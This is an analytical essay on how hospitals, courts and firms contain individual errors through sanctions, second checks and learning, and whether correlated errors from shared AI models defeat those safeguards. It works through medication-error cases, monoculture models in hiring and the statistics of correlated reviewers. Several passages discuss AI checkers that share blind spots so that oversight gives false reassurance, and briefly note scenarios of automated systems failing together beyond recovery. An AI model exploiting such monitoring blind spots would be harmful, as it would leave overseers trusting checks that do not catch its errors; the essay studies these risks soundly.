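# How institutions contain individual mistakes, and whether correlated AI failures defeat those safeguards

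## How institutions contain individual mistakes

Institutional safeguards against error are the rules and routines that keep one person's mistake from doing lasting harm. Hospitals, courts, banks and airlines use broadly similar ones. They punish carelessness, have someone else check the work, and change their procedures after studying the mistakes that still happen. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) gives everyday examples: surgical teams count their instruments so that none stays inside the patient, bookkeepers enter each transaction twice, and appeal courts review the rulings of other judges.

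Organisations now give AI models some of the work that employees used to do. Unlike an employee, one model can work for thousands of organisations at once. It can have millions of deployments, each a use of the model by a particular organisation or product. A defect in the model can therefore produce a shared error, meaning the same mistake in many deployments, and a checker that runs on the same model may miss it. Some researchers think this defeats the existing safeguards, others think institutions can cope, and a third group expects the outcome to depend on how each organisation arranges its work. Knowing how the safeguards work on people helps in judging between these views, and the records from medicine are unusually detailed.

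### A wrong prescription

In July 2001 a London doctor wrote a repeat prescription for Cathy Horton, a lawyer who had long taken 0.5 mg a day of the steroid dexamethasone. He wrote 4 mg, eight times her usual strength. Mr Justice Keith (2006), in *Horton v Evans & Anor*, reconstructed what happened next.

The pharmacist's screen showed seven earlier prescriptions, all for 0.5 mg tablets. He noticed the jump to 4 mg and looked the drug up in the standard reference book, which gave a usual range of 0.5 to 10 mg a day. Since the new dose was within that range, he dispensed it. Under the pharmacy's manual, he should have queried any change of strength with the patient or the doctor. The judge found that one such question would have exposed the mistake.

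No one sold 4 mg tablets in Britain at the time, so the pharmacist supplied 2 mg tablets and roughly doubled the number. Horton did not read the label and went on taking one a day. A few weeks later, on holiday in the United States, she asked another doctor for a repeat prescription. He read the strength and quantity off the bottle, and Horton had probably told him that it held four weeks' supply. Fifty-five 2 mg tablets over four weeks come to about 4 mg a day, so he prescribed 4 mg tablets. She took those for nearly three months, developed Cushing's syndrome (a disorder caused by excess steroid) and had a psychiatric breakdown. The mistake surfaced only when she emailed for more tablets and happened to mention 0.5 mg.

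The error had passed two professionals by then. The American doctor worked from the first doctor's mistaken figure, copied onto a bottle, so he was not really a second check. The pharmacy company argued that his prescription broke the link between its failure and the harm. The judge disagreed, because the pharmacist's failure had caused the second prescription, so the two were not "independent events". He also did not find the American doctor negligent. A doctor who repeats a long-standing prescription may ordinarily rely on the colleague who began it, so an error can get past people who are acting reasonably.

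The first doctor settled Horton's claim. The pharmacy company fought it and lost, and the High Court awarded her £1.43 million, according to the World Insurance Report.

In 1994, a research fellow at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston apparently misread the protocol for an experimental treatment and ordered a fourfold overdose of chemotherapy for two patients, according to Medical Economics' *Who caused tragic medication mistake*. At least a dozen doctors, nurses and pharmacists overlooked the error for four days, the Roanoke Times reported. One patient, the *Boston Globe* health columnist Betsy Lehman, died, and the other suffered severe heart damage. Licensing boards became involved, and the hospital rebuilt its procedures as a result of the case.

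The state medical board suspended the doctor who had prescribed the overdoses (*Doctor Disciplined for Overdoses of Chemotherapy*, Los Angeles Times). *Chemotherapy Review* (Leskovsek, 1999) describes an unusual step by the nursing board, which announced action against eighteen nurses more than four years after the overdoses. Senior people at the hospital resigned. *Organizational Change in the Face of Highly Public Errors*, by Conway and Weingart (2005), who both held senior posts there, recounts the rest. The hospital made nurses double-check high-dose orders and put trainee doctors under close supervision. It also began analysing the root causes of each critical incident and moved chemotherapy ordering onto a computer system built to make wrong doses harder to enter. Eight years of its incident reports later showed no deaths or serious injuries from chemotherapy errors in more than 800,000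 doses. These figures are the hospital's own and depend on what staff chose to report, though a death would have been hard to leave out.

### Sanctions, redundancy and learning

A sanction is a penalty for a mistake, such as damages, a fine, dismissal or loss of a licence. Horton's damages are a legal example, and the resignations at Dana-Farber are an organisational one. The reasoning, which economists have developed as deterrence theory, is that people take more care when they can be penalised for carelessness. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifty old safeguards, including the pharmacist who stands between the prescription and the patient, and describes the common remedy as "a person with something to lose, placed at a defined point in the process". It also separates answerability, the duty to explain a decision, from the consequences of that decision.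 A signed record secures the explanation, but it has little force if the signer can face no consequences.

Sanctions depend on someone fearing the penalty and being able to avoid it by taking more care. An AI model has no licence to lose, so any penalty must fall on a person or company behind it. Even among people, fear of a penalty can encourage the wrong behaviour. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

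Redundancy means a second person, system or step that can catch an error the first one missed. Courts in some places have made it a legal duty. In *Riff v. Morgan Pharmacy* (1986), a US court held that a pharmacist may be liable even after filling a prescription exactly as the doctor wrote it, because members of a health-care team must to some extent watch one another's work. Organisations also use independent double checks, in which a second person calculates the dose without seeing the first person's answer.

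A second person checking the work can catch most errors, but the rate varies widely. *Double Checks Are Worth the Time They Take* (Pharmacy Times, 2003) reports that independent checkers found 93% to 97% of the errors planted in simulations, and it puts the average miss rate at about 5%. These rates are close to the best case. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), reports similar results but also much weaker ones. In one simulation, a second nurse with a checklist caught only 15% of wrong-patient errors, compared with 80% when the checklist included a prompt to verify the patient's identity.

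Staff on real wards caught a smaller share of errors than staff in the planted-error studies. At two Boston hospitals in 1993, staff intercepted about half of physicians' drug errors, and nurses caught most of those. Staff intercepted only 2% of the errors made when giving the drug, mostly because nobody checked the nurse's work. Dana-Farber physician George Demetri cited those numbers in Oncology NEWS International's *Dana-Farber Institutes New Drug Ordering Rules* while explaining the hospital's reforms. PSNet's *Right regimen wrong cancer patient catches medical error* summarises a 2000 study of more than 3,200 chemotherapy orders, which also found that pharmacists and nurses caught about half the errors.

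Redundancy relies on the checker making mistakes on different cases from the person being checked. ISMP usefully distinguishes errors that begin with one person, such as a slip in a calculation, from errors that come from the surroundings, such as a badly designed label. A colleague who repeats the calculation will rarely make the same slip, but one who reads the same label may well make the same mistake, even if the two work independently. The error that Horton's second doctor faced came from the surroundings.

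The last mechanism is learning from failure. Legal examples include the international aviation rules that require flight recorders so that investigators can find out what happened after a crash. Dana-Farber's root-cause analysis is an organisational example. High-reliability organisations, which run dangerous operations with very few accidents, study near misses as well as every known failure, according to research reviewed in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018). *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) makes the more general claim, common in accident theory, that hazardous fields stay safe by preserving the means to report errors, contest decisions and recover, since nobody can eliminate mistakes.

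An institution can keep learning from its failures only if they are small enough to survive and different enough from one another. Dana-Farber survived its error and learned from it about supervision, ordering and reporting. A thousand copies of the same error would have taught it little more and done far more harm. Dietterich adds that some failures are so rare that even the best-run organisations cannot learn from experience how to handle them.

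### Three things called correlated failure

Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Writers on AI use the term "correlated failures" for at least three situations, each of which strains a different safeguard.

Two systems may give the same wrong answer to the same question, which weakens redundancy because a second opinion adds little if it repeats the first. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI models from seven families, most of them released in 2024 and 2025, on the same 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine were worth about two independent judges. This result applies only to that panel and those questions.

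One defect may also affect different users at different times. At Dana-Farber, a single misreading of a protocol reached two patients. Demetri pointed out that doctors give chemotherapy in repeated cycles, often with one decision at the start and no check afterwards, so that decision "can multiply many times". Similarly, a gap in a model's knowledge of a drug might mislead one clinic in March and another in June, even though the patients and the wording of the questions differ. This strains learning, because the harm depends on how soon somebody connects the cases and repairs the defect. It also strains sanctions, because the total harm may grow far beyond what any one user sees. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a wrong decision made at machine speed can repeat a million times before anyone notices.

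In a simultaneous failure, many deployments fail within the same short period, for example after one faulty update. The danger lies in recovery, because the neighbouring hospital that would normally take the overflow and the supplier that would normally send help are in trouble too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that systems which share models, data or instructions may err together without coordinating, and that links between institutions can then spread the damage. It also says that anyone who predicts such a cascade should specify the action that starts it, how it spreads and which barriers would have to fail, which is a sensible standard of proof.

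Shared blind spots and simultaneous failures often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Two models might share every blind spot and still never fail on the same day, because the questions that expose those blind spots never happen to reach both models at once. A bad update might also cause a thousand deployments to fail on the same morning, each in a different way.

### What correlation does to the numbers

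Suppose that 1,000 offices each make an error on 1% of days. Together they average 10 errors a day, however the offices are connected. If their errors are independent, the daily count stays close to 10. Its standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1, and the count falls between 4 and 16 on about 96% of days.

Now suppose that the errors are perfectly correlated, because all the offices depend on one system that fails everywhere or nowhere. On 99 days in 100 there are no errors, and on the remaining day there are 1,000. A manager who tracks only the average would see no difference from the case of independent offices. But a repair team that can handle 20 errors a day, which would almost always be enough if the offices were independent, would be fifty times too small on the bad day. The connected offices would also have fewer chances to learn from mistakes, since they would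 go a hundred days, on average, between failures, while independent offices would regularly produce errors to study.

Even a weak correlation between offices' errors can make the total number of errors much less predictable. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the spread of an average of correlated yes-or-no errors, and the same algebra gives the spread of a total. If N offices each err with probability p, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the total is Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]. For 1,000 offices that each err with probability 0.01, a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 3.1 to about 10.4. The increase is this large because the correlation applies to all 499,500 pairs of offices.

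The same reasoning applies to checkers. Take two who each miss 5% of the errors put in front of them. If their misses are independent, both miss 5% of 5%, which is 0.25%. (One study in ISMP's guidance found just this drop in practice: a double check that caught 95% of dispensing errors cut the error rate from 5% to 0.25%.) If their misses are correlated, the chance that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

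The first term is the chance that both checkers miss an error if their misses are independent. The second is the covariance, the extra chance of a joint miss because the checkers tend to miss the same things. With p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.4, the sum is 0.0025 + 0.019, or 2.15%. Out of 10,000 errors, 215 get past both checkers, compared with 25 if their misses were independent.

When the first checker has missed an error, an independent second checker still misses it only 5% of the time. At a correlation of 0.4, the second checker misses it 43% of the time (the 2.15% of errors that both miss, divided by the 5% that the first misses), which is little better than a coin toss. A slightly negative correlation helps, and at about −0.05 the two checkers never miss the same error.

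The Dana-Farber case shows that real checks can be far from independent. Twelve independent checkers who each missed 5% of errors would all miss a given error about twice in ten million billion cases. Either the staff were far less careful than the checkers in the studies, or their misses were linked. Probably both were true, since staff who handled the order later were likely to trust it.

For larger groups, statisticians use the effective number of checks, which is how many fully independent checkers would be worth as much as a given group of correlated ones:

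N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of checkers and ρ is the average correlation between any two checkers' errors. Averaging many judgments helps because one checker's errors tend to cancel another's, but errors they share do not cancel. The formula gives the number of independent checkers whose average would be as steady as the actual group's. That number falls from N when errors are uncorrelated to one when they are perfectly correlated, however large the group is.

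| Checkers | Effective number at ρ = 0.1 | Effective number at ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 |

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proves that the effective number of independent checkers can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between the checkers' errors. At a correlation of 0.4 the limit is 2.5, and an organisation that already has nine checkers gains the equivalent of about 0.03 of an independent checker by hiring a tenth. It would gain much more from one that makes different mistakes. Nine AI judges are equivalent to two independent ones when the average correlation between their errors is about 0.44.

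*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula applies directly to raw errors only when the checkers' errors are equally variable, which for yes-or-no errors means the checkers are roughly equally accurate. The formula also describes how steady an average is, as in a vote. It does not give the chance that every checker misses the same error, which is what matters to a hospital that relies on a second checker to stop a fatal dose. For example, two checkers that each miss 5% of errors, with a correlation of 0.4, have an effective number of 1.43. Raising 5% to the power 1.43 gives a joint miss rate of 1.4%, but the true rate is 2.15%.

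## The case that shared AI errors defeat the safeguards

The most pessimistic of the three positions holds that AI will make errors correlated across whole sectors, and that none of the usual safeguards will contain them. Supporters from several fields each defend part of this position. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found that monoculture, in which most decisions of one kind come from the same algorithm or model, can make decisions worse on average even when nothing unusual happens. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes the danger to redundancy: "In a monoculture, systemic failure presents as successful corroboration." Corbo (2026), in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*, expects courts that all rely on one algorithm to get worse in a way that is "not necessarily dramatic enough to be immediately noticeable".

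Put together, and with the gaps filled in, the argument has six premises:

1. Organisations converge on one AI model, or a few similar ones, because each gains by adopting the best model available.
2. Deployments of these models make the same mistakes, and do so more often than people in the same jobs would.
3. The checkers miss those mistakes too, and people take the checkers' agreement as a sign that the work is sound.
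4. Sanctions do little to prevent the mistakes, because the organisations that face the penalty cannot repair the model, and the company that can repair it may be unable to pay for the total harm.
5. Institutions discover a shared error too late, after it has affected thousands of cases that nobody connected.
6. Some shared errors strike everywhere at once and do more damage than institutions can repair.

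The claim that AI defeats the safeguards needs premises 3 (redundancy), 4 (sanctions) and 5 (learning). An error that gets past every checker does limited harm if the threat of liability has already made such errors rare, or if somebody corrects the model after the tenth case. The claim that AI merely weakens the safeguards could do without one of these premises. The stronger claim survives without premise 6 in the form that Corbo describes, a slow decline with no disaster.

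### Why every firm might adopt the same algorithm

Kleinberg and Raghavan show that organisations can all end up worse off even when each one sensibly buys whatever works best.

Their main example is hiring. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. The firms cannot see each candidate's true value, so each relies on a ranking that may contain mistakes. A firm can use its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives every firm the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

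Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 2 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. Each firm's own evaluator ranks them correctly 70% of the time and in reverse order 30%. The algorithm ranks them correctly 80% of the time and in reverse order 20%.

If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires first gets the best candidate 80% of the time and the worst one 20% of the time, for an average of 8. The other firm always gets the middle candidate, who is second on the list whether the list is right or backwards. Each firm is equally likely to go first, so each can expect (8 + 2)/2 = 5.

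If both firms use their own evaluators, the first to hire gets an average of only 7, but the second does better than before. When the first firm has taken the best candidate, the second gets 2 if its own list is right and 0 if it is backwards, an average of 1.4. When the first firm has taken the worst candidate, the second gets 10 if its list is right and 2 if it is backwards, an average of 7.6. The second firm can therefore expect 0.7 × 1.4 + 0.3 × 7.6 = 3.26, and a firm that does not know whether it will go first can expect (7 + 3.26)/2 = 5.13.

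The same method gives the results when only one firm adopts the algorithm. Each number is what a firm can expect, given its own choice and its rival's:

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 5.13 | 4.82 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 5.82 | 5.00 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it, and both get 5.00 when they could have had 5.13. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down because each driver has good reason to take it.

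The loss comes from removing a redundancy that neither firm planned. With separate evaluators, the best candidate goes unhired only if both lists are backwards, which happens 9% of the time. With the shared algorithm, the best candidate goes unhired 20% of the time, even though the algorithm is better than either evaluator alone.

In this example, the trap exists only if the algorithm is slightly better than the evaluators. If it ranked the candidates correctly more than about 83% of the time, both firms would gain by sharing it. If it were right less than about 78% of the time, a firm whose rival had adopted it would do better to keep its own evaluator.

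Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version of the result under two conditions. The first is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first name on either list is on average better than the second. This makes a fresh ranking more useful to the second firm than a copy of the first firm's. The other condition is that a firm does better against a less accurate rival, because that rival leaves more good candidates behind.

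The proof starts with an algorithm that is exactly as accurate as the human evaluators. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would rather keep its own evaluator. Improving the algorithm eventually makes that firm indifferent between the two (at about 78% in the example). At that point, adopting the algorithm is worth as much to the firm as keeping its own evaluator while its rival uses the algorithm. By the second condition, that is worth less than when neither firm uses the algorithm, so both firms are worse off if both adopt it than if neither does. A slightly better algorithm gives each firm a definite reason to adopt it, and both are still worse off than if neither had.

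For any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm will create the trap, though a given AI model may or may not fall in the harmful range. The conditions for this always hold in the Mallows model, a standard description of ranking errors in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. In the Plackett–Luce model, another standard description, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case with fifteen candidates in which a firm does better by copying its rival's ranking than by making an equally accurate one of its own.

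The losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated for particular cases are small. In one example with two firms, the loss was about 4%, and in another with three firms, each firm got 0.551 instead of 0.552. The theory allows much larger losses, though, and they point out that a small loss could last a long time because nobody would notice it.

Their model supports premise 1 by showing that competition alone may not preserve a variety of methods. It is less informative about hospitals, because a rival firm can hire a good candidate whom the first firm overlooked, but a wrong dose at one hospital gives the next no similar chance to correct the mistake. The model also assumes that human evaluators make independent mistakes, which seems optimistic for people who trained in the same places and read the same CVs. Raghavan and the philosopher Brian Hedden have since replied to parts of the wider case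 against monoculture.

### The same mistake everywhere

Hiring also shows how a shared error can harm the person being judged. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), ask when an arbitrary decision wrongs somebody. An employer might reject an applicant because its software has picked up a meaningless pattern in old data. Creel and Hellman do not think this is usually a special moral concern when one employer does it. It becomes one when the same algorithm, or several algorithms built from the same data, decides for a whole sector, because the applicant may then lose a wide range of opportunities for no good reason.

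Applicants who are wrongly rejected by one employer can apply to another, which is an informal safeguard much like a second opinion. Suppose that five employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five will reject about 3 good applicants in every 10,000. If they use the same algorithm and it gives the same verdict each time, all five will reject the same 2,000. Each employer's error rate is 20% in both cases, so an employer that audited only its own decisions would find no difference.

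Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenisation, the extent to which the same people or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. They proposed that organisations that share components, such as training data or a model, will produce more similar outcomes even when their finished systems differ. In tests on standard algorithmic fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, and generally more so for individuals than for groups. This suggests that an audit that only compares groups, such as men and women, could miss much of the problem.

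The results were mixed for foundation models, the general-purpose models that organisations adapt to their own tasks. The method of adaptation significantly affected how similar the outcomes were. This counts against the strongest form of premise 2, because two organisations that build on the same model may still have some control over how many errors they share. These were also experiments on datasets, so they do not show how often real employers reject the same people.

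Language models can repeat an omission in the same way. Corbo recounts how Judge Kevin Newsom of a US federal appeals court experimented with asking ChatGPT for the ordinary meanings of words. It described a "toboggan" only as a sled, although in some regions the word also means a knitted cap. A judge from one of those regions would probably notice the omission. But if every court relied on the same model, the regional sense could disappear from the law without any judge deciding to exclude it.

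*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, describes Claude's responses as "more like *policies* than individual choices". Because so many people send Claude messages, it should imagine 1,000 different users sending the same one and choose the response that would be best across all of them. The passage is mainly about misuse, since a few of the 1,000 might intend harm. But the reasoning applies just as well to mistakes, because Claude may give the same wrong answer to many people who ask a common question.

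Anthropic cites the risk of repeated errors as one reason for Claude to be cautious about acting on its own judgment, for example when it finds apparent evidence of fraud in the middle of a task. The same error may recur across many conversations and may be harder to correct than one employee's error. In most such cases, Anthropic therefore wants Claude to raise concerns or decline to continue rather than do anything more drastic. This shows that a leading developer takes the problem seriously, but it does not measure how often Claude's errors repeat. Anthropic also tells Claude that it need not act as if it were the last line of defence against misuse, because the company and its business customers have independent safeguards. Those who think shared errors defeat the safeguards would question how independent they remain once AI models run them too.

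### When agreement misleads

People in institutions generally treat agreement as evidence that a decision is right. Once a second pharmacist has approved a dose, everyone else has a reason to stop worrying about it. This is sensible as long as the two pharmacists tend to make different mistakes.

Gradient Institute argues that AI removes the reason for this trust, but that people keep trusting out of habit. When several AI agents run on the same model, or on models with similar training, one unusual case can lead them all to the same wrong answer, with each confident and none objecting. The supervisor sees several reviewers agree, just as they would if the answer were correct. This failure is harder to notice than a missing check because the record shows that the check took place.

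The arithmetic is worse than it may sound. Suppose that two reviewers answer the same yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 10% of the time:

| Correlation between their errors | How often they agree | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 1.2% |
| 0.4 | 89% | 5.2% |
| 1 | 100% | 10% |

As the correlation rises, the reviewers agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. A manager who used the agreement rate to measure quality would think quality was improving. The reviewers would disagree on 11% of questions at a correlation of 0.4, compared with 18% if their errors were independent, so there would also be fewer disagreements to investigate. Correlations of this size are plausible. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer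 60% of the time.

False corroboration is much older than AI. A London doctor and an American doctor both prescribed Cathy Horton 4 mg, but the second had relied on the first, so their agreement did not confirm the dose. Courts are open to a similar problem because judges follow precedent. Corbo worries that errors from a shared model could create bad precedents. Each later ruling that followed one would make the mistake look better established. Corbo offers no data on whether this has happened, and an appeal court that reasoned for itself could still stop it.

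The argument is strongest where no outside evidence can prove the reviewers wrong. If five AI models agree that an applicant would make a poor employee, nobody hires the applicant and the prediction goes untested. By contrast, if they approve faulty software, it may crash the same day and reveal the mistake. Medicine lies in between. Horton's overdose made her ill, but it took months for anyone to connect the illness with the dose.

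Gradient Institute still recommends redundancy, with AI reviewers mixed with people and rule-based checks. It also recommends treating unanimous agreement on an ambiguous or unfamiliar question as a possible warning. This advice assumes that organisations can still find reviewers who make different mistakes, which would be false if premise 3 were true in its strongest form.

### Proof, measurement and conjecture

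The six premises rest on very different kinds of support:

| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Organisations converge on the same models | Proof that this can happen, and can hurt everyone, in a model of two firms; conjecture about real sectors |
| 2. Deployments make the same mistakes, more than people would | Measurements of overlap between AI systems; the comparison with people needs separate evidence |
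| 3. Checkers miss the mistakes, and their agreement reassures people | Proof that correlated agreement is worth less; measurements of how far AI errors overlap; conjecture about how people respond |
| 4. Sanctions do little to prevent them | Conjecture |
| 5. Institutions discover them too late | Conjecture |
| 6. Some strike at once and exceed the capacity to recover | Conjecture |

The proofs show what follows if errors are correlated or if firms face certain choices, but they cannot establish that real hospitals and courts are in that situation. The measurements come closer to showing this, but most are of models answering test questions outside any institution. The case for premises 4 and 5 is so far an argument from scale, like the warning by Rosenbacke and colleagues about wrong decisions made at machine speed. Premise 6 relies on scenarios. In the best known, the AI safety researcher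 Paul Christiano describes automated systems failing together in a way that people cannot recover from.

All the premises together can also be much less likely than any one of them. If each of the first five were 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all five are true would be only 33%. They are probably not independent. Strong evidence that AI models make the same mistakes would also make it more likely that AI checkers miss them. But it could count against premise 5, since people have thousands of chances to notice an error that appears in thousands of cases.

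## The case that institutions can cope with shared AI errors

On the more optimistic view, AI models will share errors, but institutions can live with most of them and repair the rest. Manish Raghavan, whose work with Kleinberg helped to start the worry about shared errors, has since defended monoculture with Brian Hedden. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) work through the main objections, mostly using hiring as their example. They think that some have force but that none is decisive against monoculture in general.

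### Who goes without a job

The best-known objection to a shared hiring algorithm is that it will reject the same people everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people without one is fixed too. Two firms with the same list cannot both hire the person at the top, so one of them has to hire someone lower down.

The paper's smallest example has three candidates (A, B and C) and two firms with one job each. Firm 1 chooses first. Nobody knows anything about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely. If the firms share an algorithm, C goes without a job only when the algorithm ranks C last, which happens in 2 of the 6 possible rankings.

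With separate algorithms there are 6 × 6 = 36 possible pairs of rankings:

| Firm 1's first choice | Firm 1 rankings that fit | Firm 2 rankings that leave C without a job | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 (B above C) | 6 |
| B | 2 | 3 (A above C) | 6 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 |

C misses out in 12 of the 36 pairs, again one in three. In every pair, one of the three candidates misses out, and when the rankings are random, each candidate is equally likely to be the one who does.

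Hedden and Raghavan answer a similar worry about race and gender, that sharing an algorithm is riskier for a minority. Suppose that 90 firms will each hire one of 100 candidates. If the firms share one algorithm, the ten candidates it ranks lowest miss out, and one algorithm is far more likely to put a whole minority in the bottom ten than 90 different algorithms are to all do so. But with different algorithms, people can miss out without being in any firm's bottom ten. If each firm has a different favourite, someone whom all 90 firms rank second will not get a job.

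The risk to a group therefore depends on which algorithms are available. If every algorithm ranks some group last, sharing one guarantees that a group is shut out. If none does, sharing one guarantees that no group is shut out, whereas using separate algorithms could still exclude a group by accident.

They also doubt that a shared algorithm would reject the same people year after year, since any decent one would respond to new qualifications and recent work. Separate algorithms can also keep rejecting the same person. If Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C, Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, and each hires its top choice, neither hires B. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B is still not hired.

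Hedden and Raghavan find arguments on both sides about whether applicants can improve their own chances. When firms use different algorithms, sending more applications tends to lead to a better job, but the people who can send the most are often already better off. A shared algorithm gives all applicants the same target, which may encourage them to work on raising their score rather than improving their skills.

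One of their points in favour of monoculture is that a single algorithm may be easier to inspect for bias, because the results follow directly from one ranking. With many algorithms, the results also depend on how the rankings interact and on which firm hires first.

A study of real applications partly supports them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers 4.2 million applications that one vendor, pymetrics, scored for 156 employers. Overall, the vendor's algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The first rate is 90% of the second, above the 80% threshold below which US regulators may suspect discrimination. But among individual positions with enough data, about 11% fell significantly below that threshold for Black applicants, and these positions received more than a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

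No single employer's records could have shown how widespread the disparities were. But a shared algorithm is easier to inspect only if its owner allows it. Pymetrics voluntarily gave access to the researchers, who worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same.

### When there is no fixed number of places

In the example of five employers who each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants, sharing an algorithm shut out far more people than independent mistakes did. Hedden and Raghavan would object that each firm in this example hires everyone who reaches a fixed pass mark, so more people find work under separate algorithms only because there are more jobs. The objection is fair for most hiring, since a firm that needs ten engineers will usually go down its list until it has ten.

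Even in hiring, the number of jobs filled may not be entirely fixed. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) describes how firms with the same scores may pursue the same candidates and waste interviews on people who take jobs elsewhere. Hedden and Raghavan accept that some searches could fail for this reason.

Pymetrics did use a pass mark at the screening stage. It used 555 models for 1,746 positions and assessed applicants on largely the same set of online games. Bommasani and colleagues found that, of the people who applied to ten positions, the algorithms rejected 4% for all ten. The average application had a 41.8% chance of rejection, so if the decisions had been independent, roughly 2 in 10,000 would have been rejected for all ten. This estimate is rough because some positions are harder to get than others, but the researchers allowed for this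 and still found more people rejected for every position than chance would produce.

Some of those applicants may simply have been weak candidates, which the researchers couldn't check because they had no separate measure of ability. They compared their results with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, rejections by different companies looked independent. But the economists had designed the fictional applicants to be about equally appealing, so there was less reason for any of them to be rejected everywhere. The pymetrics records also don't show who eventually got a job. If the employers filled every post anyway, each person shut out made room for someone else, as Hedden and Raghavan would expect.

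The researchers ran a random sample of 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. The models differed enough that everyone in the sample had a chance, but sharing a vendor still made the search harder. To bring the chance of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, an applicant would have to try 25 positions, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

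A patient or a benefits claimant has no such protection. If an algorithm misses one person's cancer, nobody else receives the diagnosis instead, and a benefits office can wrongly refuse every eligible claimant. Suppose 10,000 eligible people apply for a benefit, the office wrongly refuses 10% of them, and an independent appeal repeats the mistake in 10% of those cases. That leaves 100 people wrongly refused. If the appeal relies on the same algorithm as the first decision and reaches the same answers, 1,000 people are wrongly refused.

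Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. They do accept that sharing can exclude more people where one person can win everything, and give film awards as an example. They think lending resembles hiring "to a first approximation", because lenders have a certain amount of money to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt. I'd be less sure about that: 

a bank that finds too few acceptable borrowers can put its money elsewhere, so if every bank used the same algorithm, total lending could fall.

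### Pooling information and trying new options

Even when the number of places is fixed, it matters who gets them. In the example with candidates worth 10, 2 and 0, the shared algorithm left the best candidate unhired more than twice as often as separate evaluators did. Hedden and Raghavan concede that if a shared algorithm is only about as good as each separate one, the separate algorithms together hold more information and tend to pick better people.

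Their answer is an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines many others, for instance by averaging their scores. They tested this in simulations with 1,000 candidates, whose true quality had a standard deviation of 1. Each algorithm's estimate was the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. An ordinary shared algorithm gives every firm the same error, whereas an ensemble of ten averages ten errors, which cuts the standard deviation to 0.5/√10, or about 0.16.

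The ensemble chose the best candidates, separate algorithms were a close second, and the ordinary shared algorithm did worst. The ensemble uses all the estimates in every decision, while firms with separate algorithms each use only their own.

The errors in these simulations were independent, which makes both the ensemble and the separate algorithms look better than they would if errors were correlated. At a correlation of 0.4, ten estimates provide only as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and averaging them would leave an error of about 0.34. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point against critics of shared algorithms, who often compare a shared algorithm with people whose mistakes are unrelated. People's mistakes can also be correlated, as when hiring managers in general tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents.

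An ensemble may also be impractical, as they admit. Including the judgment of every firm's hiring managers would mean continually asking them for it, which might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. An ensemble, however accurate, also still gives everyone the same answer, so there is no second opinion when it is wrong.

Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to help, because a firm that finds good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks will profit from them. They cite a theorem that when firms can choose their own methods, they achieve at least half of the best possible total result. They say the shortfall is usually much smaller than half.

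Perhaps the most compelling objection, in their view, is that a shared algorithm may stop people from trying unfamiliar options. A good option can look bad after an unlucky start, and if everyone then picks whatever looks best, nobody learns that it was good. Imagine a new drug that is better than the old one but has a 20% chance of early results poor enough for doctors to drop it. If all doctors follow one shared record, the drug has a 20% chance of being abandoned everywhere. If five groups keep separate records and their luck is independent, the chance that all five drop it is about 3 in 10,000. Somebody would still have to compare the records to learn which drug was better.

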